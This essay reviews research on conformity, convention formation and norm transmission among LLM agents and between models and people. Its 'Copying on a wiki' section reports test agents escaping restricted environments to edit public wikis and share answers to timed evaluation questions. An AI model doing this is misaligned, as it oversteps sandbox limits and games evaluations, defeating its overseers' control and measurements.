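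Agreement has to come from the longer memory. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), groups of 16 Gemini agents played a similar game, and their choices fit a rule called fictitious play. An agent following this rule predicts that its next partner will choose as recent partners did, and picks the letter most likely to match. If two letters are in play and each agent always picks the one that most of its last five partners used, a letter with 70% support rises to 84%, as it would with a conformist exponent of 1.9. The game rewards this conformity because the most common letter is the one most likely to match the next partner's choice.

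### How a group acquires a bias

The groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though no letter is better than another. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. An agent with an empty memory picks M 50.8% of the time, which is within the range of chance. After one game, it picks M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the four possible outcomes, which is still within that range.

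The bias appears at the third choice. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, plays M next 85% of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would play Q 85% of the time when the letters were swapped, but it does so only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56% of the time on the third choice. M therefore appears in more matches, and agents keep letters that match. An even split is unstable among learners who follow the majority, so a small bias is enough to decide the outcome. The base version of Llama 3.1 developed a similar bias by its second choice, so post-training isn't needed to produce it.

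Testing one agent alone can be misleading about what a group will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded a model's probabilities of choosing each of two words, such as "her" and "his", for every possible memory, and used them to simulate much larger groups. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay".

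Chance mattered less in larger groups, as drift theory predicts. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

This affects whether such a convention counts as a norm. Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as a norm only if similar groups could settle on a different one. For example, Indian villages with similar land and rainfall vary in how they divide the harvest between landlords and labourers. Small groups in the naming game meet this condition, but groups above the threshold size don't, because the model's own tendencies determine the result in advance. The experimenters also award the points for matching, so the game doesn't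 show which conventions models would enforce on one another without those points.

### How many dissenters it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds a convention. After all the agents had agreed on one of two letters, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other. The whole group switched if there were enough committed agents, and otherwise it settled into a mixture of the two letters.

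The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely by model. Among Llama 3 agents with a memory of three games, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker letter, or one agent in a group of 48. Among Llama 2 agents it could take 67%, a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

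The existence of a threshold is itself a sign of conformity. Under unbiased copying, any committed minority eventually wins. If 2% of a large group is committed, the number of holdouts halves about every 34 generations. Under the conformist formula, a committed share must instead exceed the largest value of

(o − o^f) / (1 + o)

where o is the odds of the new variant in the whole group, between 0 and 1. This comes to 9% for an exponent of 1.43, 17% for 2 and 25% for 3. However large the exponent, it never exceeds 50%, so a threshold of 67% requires an added preference for the established letter. The experiments agree, since the letter that groups favoured from the start took more committed agents to dislodge.

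### Recall or coordination

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's code builds in a tendency to keep the last letter that matched, which would make agreement trivial. They also object, more generally, that the models have already learned the game from their training text. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, but fewer predicted that everybody would converge.

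In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule about matched letters as a standard part of the game. They reply to the second objection that the models misjudge their situation. They asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent acting on that belief would stick with the first letter that matched, and different pairs would get stuck on different letters. A model reciting the known solution also wouldn't give up an established convention, yet committed minorities overturned conventions and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned some on their own.

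The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a textbook to favour M over Q after two failures. It is less convincing about the local rule of repeating what works, which the models may well have learned from descriptions of such games. But knowing that rule doesn't guarantee the textbook outcome, since groups with tightly clustered connections in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment usually ended up with several competing letters. Where the rule comes from matters most to researchers who use model groups as stand-ins for people. Even there, the contrast between models and people isn't absolute, as Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students reach the textbook solution more often than other people do.

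### Opinions without a reward

Conformity also appears when nothing rewards agreement. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as rehabilitative and punitive justice. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated which one it supported. The probability of choosing opinion A closely followed

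P(A) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore 2β(m + h). Near an even split, β plays the same role as the conformist exponent, and h is a preference for A that doesn't depend on the group.

If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members like less. At β = 2, for example, a group that starts unanimous for B will stay mostly with B even if each agent would choose A up to 74% of the time when the group is evenly divided. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of opinion pairs met both conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model.

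Both outcomes occurred in groups of Gemma agents. Groups that started out evenly divided between defining gender by self-identification and by biological sex always moved to self-identification, but when 90% of agents started out favoring biological sex, nearly all groups kept that view. On energy, groups came to favor renewables over fossil fuels from every starting point. Adding 35 agents with fixed opinions on the gender question moved a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after those agents left. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

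The agents' sampling temperature of 0.2 is unlikely to be the main cause of this conformity. It could have sharpened mild preferences, but the curve hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.5 in the two models that the researchers checked. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that how strongly agents follow the majority depends on the model's capabilities and the size of the group. Less capable models stop coordinating above a certain group size, while some of the most capable can agree in groups larger than people usually manage.

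### Group pressure in frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. They replaced the lines with ten sentences that each had a missing word. Six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first filled in each blank 100 times to show which words each model used and how often. The models then chose from four options, two of these words and two poor alternatives. They did this first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often.

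When both words were among the model's own common answers, one other participant raised the share of the less popular word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. The first five accounted for nearly all of that increase. The effect of ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ten had a somewhat smaller effect than five on GPT-6 Sol.

A word's closeness in meaning to the model's favourite mattered more than the number of participants. When the models had never produced a word on their own, ten participants raised its share by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the favourite, 24 points if it was moderately close, and zero if it was distant. As with the sandwich metaphor, the lack of change for distant words need not reflect any special resistance, since adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a very rare answer barely changes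 its probability. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a small group could still lead a model to a distant answer through a series of plausible steps, though they didn't test this.

The experiment measures conformity in Asch's sense, which is how much weight a model gives to other people's answers compared with its own. It can't show conformist bias, the tendency to exaggerate a majority, because the participants in these prompts were always unanimous, and an unbiased learner would copy a unanimous group too. Testing for that bias would require showing the model divided groups, as De Marzo and colleagues did.

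### Copying on a wiki

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an accident in May and June 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their restricted test environments. They used the wikis to share questions and answers. An agent typically lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so one wave of agents could pass information to the next only through the wiki pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames.

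The agents copied what they could see. They chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the list of recent edits. They built usernames from a few recurring pieces, such as "Scout" and "Helper", and only 6% of the pieces in a name were new. "Watcher" was common one day and "Scout" three days later, apparently just because an agent had used it first.

The copying rule is clearest in wording. The researchers tracked 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. They compared the form each username used first with the forms already on the page. The chance of using a form rose almost as fast as its share of the page, with a slope of 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms.

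In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses across the wiki. The agents chose the page's more common form 72% of the time. This suggests the page had more influence than the wider wiki, but it doesn't show that the agents exaggerated majorities, since unbiased copying from the page would give a similar result.

The copying looks close to unbiased. The researchers' formula is a straight line, with a small chance that an agent ignores the page and writes what it would have written anyway. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. For the coined terms, the chances of writing each form when only the other was visible add up to 9% on average. If the two chances are equal, a form with 70% of the page gets 68% of new uses, whereas a conformist rule with an exponent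 of 2 would give it 84%. A mild conformist bias remains possible, because pages tended to be internally consistent, and the two rules hardly differ when a page is nearly uniform. The record also shows only what was visible to an agent, not what it read.

Differences in both the models and the tasks may explain why agents copied in proportion on the wiki but exaggerated majorities in the opinion experiments. An agent that must choose a side after reading a list of votes may treat the majority as the answer. Adding a line to a page is much closer to pretraining, in which the best prediction matches the frequencies. If the task matters in this way, a model has no single conformist exponent, and agents may conform more in a vote than in a shared document.

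### Values in simulated conversations

Most of these studies concern arbitrary words or one-word opinions. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, examined broader values over repeated conversations. They gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds of real respondents to the World Values Survey and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. Agents from different cultures discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and the cost of university, and kept summaries of their earlier conversations. Another model judged which values the agents expressed.

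By the strict criterion, only 1.9% of GPT-4o agents changed their values over the conversations, compared with 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% for the small Gemma 4 E4B. The main problem was that only 44%, 45% and 32% of the agents, respectively, expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. An instruction to be persuasive raised the odds of failure three- to fivefold. In a smaller test with 82 agents, the success rates rose to 71%, 68% and 39% when the researchers removed the demographic details and left only the values.

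Moderate positions declined most. At the start, 19.8% of agents were assigned the middle position on both scales, but by the end only 13.0% expressed it with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The combination of traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to between 18% and 39%. Several rare combinations also became more common, which conformity within the population wouldn't produce. The models' own leanings are a likelier cause, and so are the topics, since it is hard to discuss unemployment benefits without mentioning economic security.

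The low rates of change are also less reassuring than they look. The researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two, so the measure understates late changes. But if the rates are even roughly right, social influence caused little of the damage. Most of the moderate agents were never moderate in conversation, so their peers could not learn a moderate view from them.

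### Where minority norms hold out

In the basic naming game, any agent can meet any other, so a minority convention has nowhere to persist. Real agents mostly deal with a limited set of partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of up to 100,000 agents on networks, using the recorded probabilities of four models. Sparse networks slowed agreement by up to a factor of twelve. Reshuffling the connections before every game typically brought agreement 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the slowest cases. Stable neighbours therefore help local conventions last longer, but in nearly all cases the whole population eventually settled on one word.

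Local conventions lasted longer in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups. Every agent had three neighbours, but in some networks those neighbours were mostly connected to one another. Agents inside these clusters matched more often than agents that linked clusters. A longer memory made the clustered groups settle into their separate conventions sooner. Clustering probably explains much of why local conventions lasted longer, since an agent's neighbours in a large random network are seldom connected to each other. Having ten letters to choose from instead of two may also have helped these conventions last.

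Clusters protect a minority by making it a local majority. Suppose 5% of agents follow the rule that guests keep their shoes on, and they all work in one shared document. An agent that joins them sees almost everyone following the rule, so copying or conformity maintains it there, though either would probably erase it in a mixed population. Conventions on the wiki were clustered in this way, and two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to take the same form if they were on the same page.

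A minority can also spread its norm, and how large it must be depends on its position in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested committed agents in networks of 10,000 agents, where most had a handful of neighbours and a few hubs had dozens. The median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Conventions were usually easier to overturn in networks than in fully mixed groups, but Llama's stronger conventions were harder to overturn in networks.

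On a wiki, an agent can gain influence by writing early, as it could by being well connected, because the first writer on a page supplies all the examples the next agent sees there. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia argue that newly coined terms are the easiest to introduce because models have no competing habit. By the same reasoning, a custom invented for one workspace should be easy to establish, while models would keep returning to habit when a rule contradicts what they usually say. Even an established custom lasts only as long as the text that carries it. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost all of the agents' pages, typically about fifteen days after their creation.

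## Field evidence: model output returning to human speech, opinion and the web

Unlike the agents' wiki pages, most text that models publish stays on the web. For a norm to pass from models to people and back, models must write a good share of what people read, people must adopt some of it, and the changed text must alter later models. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

### How much of the web models write

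Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest survey of web text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models, across 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

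Other estimates vary widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the same archive for the Pew Research Center. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only English pages new to the Internet Archive. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports figures for new articles and listicles from Graphite, a search-marketing firm.

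| Source | Pages counted | Date | Model-written or model-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
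| Axios, citing Graphite | New English articles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

Much of the web is older than chatbots, so the share is higher among new pages. Figures for new pages are also less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset. Two estimates for all English pages, from the same archive and a month apart, are 33% and 10%, a difference that page age can't explain. Both rely mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram, which recognises wording typical of models.

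A detector misses some model-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If p is the true share of model-written pages, s the fraction of them that the detector catches, and e the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = p·s + (1 − p)·e

Visokay and colleagues estimated the detector's false positive rate, e, from pages saved before 2022, when models wrote very little of the web. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. It caught about 72% of test texts that models had written entirely in English. Given the error rates for English, if the detector flags 20% of English pages, the estimated share written by models is 23%.

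Bestvater and colleagues made no such correction. Their version of the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021, so it was evidently stricter. By the same formula, their figure of 10% is compatible with a true share of 33% only if their detector caught about 28% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. That could happen if many of those pages were written by people and lightly edited by a model. This matters for norms because an edited page may still express its human author's view.

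The narrow statistical range that Visokay and colleagues report, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. The second detector they added for English pages did hardly better than chance on real web pages, by their own diagnostics. For other languages, they assume that Open Pangram catches about 36% of model-written text, a figure from tests on the output of 2023 models. They regard 36% as a minimum. If the detector catches twice as much, their estimate for non-English pages would fall from 17% to about 8%.

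Model-written text is also unevenly distributed. It appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, 11.6% of pages from the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's network of links, and about 6% of pages from American government and university sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less model-written text. Common Crawl misses most social media, but *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts up to mid-2024 and roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora.

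If models wrote a quarter of the corpus, low-temperature sampling would make a minority norm only slightly rarer in it. The drop would be larger for a norm that appears mostly in new articles, because models write about half of those.

### Words that people pick up

Influence on vocabulary is the easiest to count. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common on web pages since 2023, and that some words models overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–21 and 2023–24. Words that models favour became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15%, while comparable words fell by 4.5%. But we can't tell from writing alone whether people have changed their habits, because a model may have supplied the words.

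Unscripted speech is better evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found more of these words in talks at machine-learning conferences, but those speakers may have been reading from notes that a model helped to write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used 22 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. After 2022, 20 words that models overuse became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms hardly changed. However, only five of the 20 words rose significantly, and two others, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly.

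*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. The researchers compared each word with a mixture of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than this comparison predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the test with earlier, made-up release dates. Sports podcasts showed no increase in "delve".

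The rise then reversed. In the most recent months, "delve" was 15% less common than predicted in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a general sample. Newer models use the word less, which could explain a return to its old level but not a fall below it. People had probably begun to avoid a word they associated with chatbots. This is prestige bias in reverse, where people drop a variant because of who else uses it. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, kept their gains. People would find it even harder to tell that a recommendation to take off their shoes came from a chatbot.

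Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can cause such changes by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used randomly chosen synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After a three-minute distraction, with new pictures and no chatbot, the figures were 58% and 23%. The effect is clearly causal, but the test came only minutes later, and people have little at stake in choosing between words like "mug" and "cup".

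### Opinions and shared style

Norms are more like opinions than word choices, and the evidence on opinions comes mostly from short experiments. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant set to favour one side of a debate. It changed both the arguments people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. This showed that an assistant can shift opinions, but the researchers had chosen the direction. In a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, writing suggestions moved Indian participants' prose towards Western styles, as we would expect if Western writing dominates the training text.

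Other experiments measure variety across writers. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that people who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more alike. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts. Models kept the core content when they rewrote texts, but reduced variation in the complexity of the writing and weakened clues to the writers' identity. As Liapis and Panagopoulos point out, such studies mostly cover single sessions or limited samples, so they don't show whether the effects add up across a community.

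Dolezal and colleagues looked for such effects on the web. Pages their detector attributed to models were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high for positive tone. In months with more model-written text, new pages overall were also more alike and more positive. Writing style did not become significantly more uniform, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed it had.

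The monthly comparison is weak evidence of causation. The share of model-written text rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would show a similar correlation. Model-written pages may also resemble one another because people use models for a narrow range of subjects, such as marketing.

Machine rewriting doesn't always reduce variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that machine-rewritten articles can make coverage of a topic more varied if they differ enough from existing articles. But rewrites by one DeepSeek model left out named people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human adaptations did. A collection of texts can therefore become more varied by one measure while losing the details that tie a custom to a particular place.

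### Whether the changed text alters later models

Dolezal and colleagues argue that future models will inevitably train on a great deal of model-written text. They expect this to affect pretraining more than post-training, for which developers mostly produce new data. But they did not test any later model. Retraining experiments show that model-written text can change a model's output, but not that it has changed the assistants people use.

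"Delve" provides a small test. If web text largely determined a new model's habits, later models should have used the word more as it spread. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours it much less than earlier GPT models did, so the word's spread online did not determine the model's habit. OpenAI may have trained the habit away or filtered the text. A stronger test would be to train one model on a full web crawl and another on the same crawl without the pages a detector flags as model-written, then compare the norms the two models express.

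The loop can also continue without retraining. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish the technical loop, in which models learn from model output, from a social one, in which people and institutions adopt a model's phrasing and pass it on to each other. They cite an estimate that by late 2024, models had helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. A phrase in such a release has the institution's prestige behind it, even if it came from a model.

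### One teacher for everybody

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished between learning from parents and one-to-many transmission, in which a single teacher or leader reaches a whole population. When everyone learns from their own parents, a new custom spreads slowly and families stay different, whereas a single teacher can change everyone at once and make them alike. A language model is an unusual case of one-to-many transmission because, as Yakura and colleagues note, it merges many voices into one but delivers it in separate conversations. The answers people get come from the same probabilities but can still differ.

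Suppose that each year a fraction m of the people in a town take their view about shoes from a model, which recommends taking them off with probability g. The others copy one another without bias. If x is the share of the town that favours taking shoes off, then a year later it is

x′ = (1 − m)x + m·g

Each year, support in a town moves a fraction m of the way towards g, the share of the model's answers that are in favour. If m is 10%, two towns with 90% and 10% support start 80 points apart and are only 28 points apart after ten years, whatever the value of g. If g is one half, opinion within each town becomes more varied while the two towns become more alike. If the model always gives the same answer, variety within and between towns shrinks in the long run. When a developer changes g, every town starts to move in the new direction in the same year.

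Such a teacher can also preserve the past. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, points out that writing, schools and courts all keep old traits in circulation, and that a floppy disk still represents the save function on computers. A model that learned from old text can do the same. Suppose that support for a norm would rise by c points a year if people were left to themselves, but the model expresses the level of support from L years ago. The yearly rise then settles at

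c / (1 + mL)

If m is 10% and the model's information is ten years old on average, the norm changes half as fast as it otherwise would. This assumes that developers keep updating the model so that the delay stays the same. If the model is never updated, a norm that would otherwise rise by 2 points a year eventually stops 20 points above the level the model learned.

Under one-to-many transmission, people should therefore converge quickly on the model's norms, and change should then slow. The rise of "delve" fits the first prediction, but these field studies don't test the second. Developers can offset this slowdown by teaching a model current norms in post-training.

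### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" for a state in which some ideas become and stay dominant while the alternatives fade or vanish. They argue that people and models can reach this state by double-counting the same evidence.

Suppose someone who is fairly sure that guests should take their shoes off tells a model so, and the model learns from the conversation. When this person later asks the model for advice, the answer partly reflects their own earlier opinion, but they treat it as independent support and become more confident. The model then learns from their greater confidence and passes it on to everyone else, who also mistake its answers for independent support.

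In the mathematical version, one model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. Confidence is the reciprocal of the variance, so confidence from independent sources adds up. The model adds the confidence of every person, multiplied by a trust factor λ1, and each person adds the model's confidence, multiplied by λ2. A factor of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself, and 0 means ignoring them. Some of the model's earlier confidence therefore returns to it through each of the N − 1 people. After a full round trip, it is

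(N − 1)λ1λ2

times as large as before.

If this number is above 1, the echo grows exponentially. Real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so they never catch up, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value that depends on its early errors. If the number is 1 or below, the group still finds the truth but is overconfident.

With 100 people and one model, N is 101. If both trust factors are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, exactly 1. Raising both to 0.11 gives 1.21. After 50 round trips, the original echo is almost 14,000 times as large, while the real evidence has grown about a hundredfold. Lowering both to 0.09 gives 0.81, and all the echoes together inflate the model's confidence only about fivefold.

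How much trust lock-in requires depends largely on whether the model adds up its users' confidence or averages it. If it adds, tiny amounts of trust would seem to be enough with 100 million users, although Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to fall as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private conversation with five friends. If it averages, λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ2 to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the model more than themselves. Pretraining is closer to averaging, because it matches the frequencies of views in text.

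The proof also concerns a quantity with a true value, which a norm about shoes doesn't have. The same mechanism could still make a norm's accidental early lead permanent, which wouldn't happen in a chain that converges on the learner's own bias.

Qiu and colleagues illustrated the idea by having GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 simulated people and an "authority". The simulated people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the authority read all their opinions and issued a summary, and they revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started out divided around the midpoint and had gathered at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

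The simulated agents converged, but double-counting may not be the cause. Copies of one model share leanings, and groups of models often follow majorities without any central authority. The agents also received no new evidence that could have corrected them. Starting each topic from opposite majorities would help separate these explanations.

### What happened in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users, in WildChat's record of 837,989 conversations over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

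They describe sudden but sustained drops in diversity after the site switched to new GPT versions, but their statistical test looks for a sudden change in the slope of the trend. The reasoning is that most other influences change smoothly and wouldn't alter the slope on exactly that date. By the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. But at the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of their six measures showed no significant change.

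Over the whole year, value-related concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. For GPT-3.5, three of the six measures rose significantly and two fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may have risen because users learned to make better use of a versatile tool. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts.

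A change in who used the site could produce a similar pattern. To check, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity. All six measures fell after new versions, but only two of the declines were significant. News events or the school calendar could also have changed the trend near a switch to a new version, and coincidence is hard to rule out with only three switches.

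Even a real effect of new versions wouldn't establish a feedback loop. A new model with different tendencies could change what all its users write about at the same time, as one-to-many transmission predicts, without having learned anything from them. The measure also covers only topics, and a hundred users who all ask about immigration may hold very different views on it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

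### Shared and personalised assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach less drastic conclusions with a model of writing style. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and settles on a mixture of that style and the assistant's:

style = (1 − c) × preferred style + c × assistant's style

Here c is the pressure to conform, which can arise, for example, when editors reward standard prose. With a single assistant that never changes, writers become more alike but keep some of their differences unless c is 1.

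If a shared assistant keeps learning from its users and all writers have the same c, it moves to the average of their preferred styles, whatever style it started with. The writers' styles also move towards that average, but they still differ from one another as much as they would with the fixed assistant.

Personalised assistants learn partly from their own user and partly from everyone. Thejaswi and colleagues find that such assistants can preserve lasting differences between writers. The table shows their equations applied to two writers, one who prefers to open 80% of letters formally and one who prefers 20%, with c set to 0.75 and an assistant that starts at 90%.

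| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never changes | 87.5% | 72.5% | 15 points |
| Shared, learns from both equally | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 points |
| Personalised, learns half from its user and half from both | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Personalised, learns only from its user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Writers who conform less have more influence on a shared assistant. If the first writer's c is 0.5 and the second's is 0.9, the assistant settles at 70% instead of 50%, because the first writer's text reflects more of their own preference. A stubborn minority could pull the shared norm towards itself in this way, as committed agents did in the naming game.

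These results depend on people having preferences that the assistant can't change. If people's preferences drifted towards the assistant's style, the shared versions would eventually remove all differences. The assistant also learns without any bias of its own, unlike the models in the chain experiments.

Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation and argue that it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. The two positions are compatible, since a population can stay diverse while each person's views become stuck. But with one person per assistant, the lock-in threshold becomes λ1λ2 > 1, so at least one of the two would have to trust the other more than itself, a much stronger requirement than with 100 people.

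Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. Each writer gains from clear, standard prose but ignores the value that their distinctive writing has for others. Writers can therefore conform more than is best for everyone, even when each chooses sensibly.

### A strategy that people kept

Machines can also add variants that people would be unlikely to find on their own. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,155 participants tried to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. People rarely tried it because they tend to avoid losses, but a learning program found it after less than five minutes of training.

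The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human. Players saw the scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

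In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, which began with machines, people in every later generation used the machines' strategy. In the other six, people learned it at first but later lost it. In 14 of the 15 all-human populations, nobody found it. In each generation of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of players described the strategy in their own words, which shows that they understood it.

Conformity would have worked against a strategy that only three of the eight original players used. The strategy spread because 87% of players chose to learn from whoever had the highest score.

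Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. Most moral and social norms do not meet the last condition, because no score shows, for example, whether guests should take off their shoes. The machines in the study had also learned by trial and error in the game, whereas a language model that learns norms from human text mostly starts with variants people already have.
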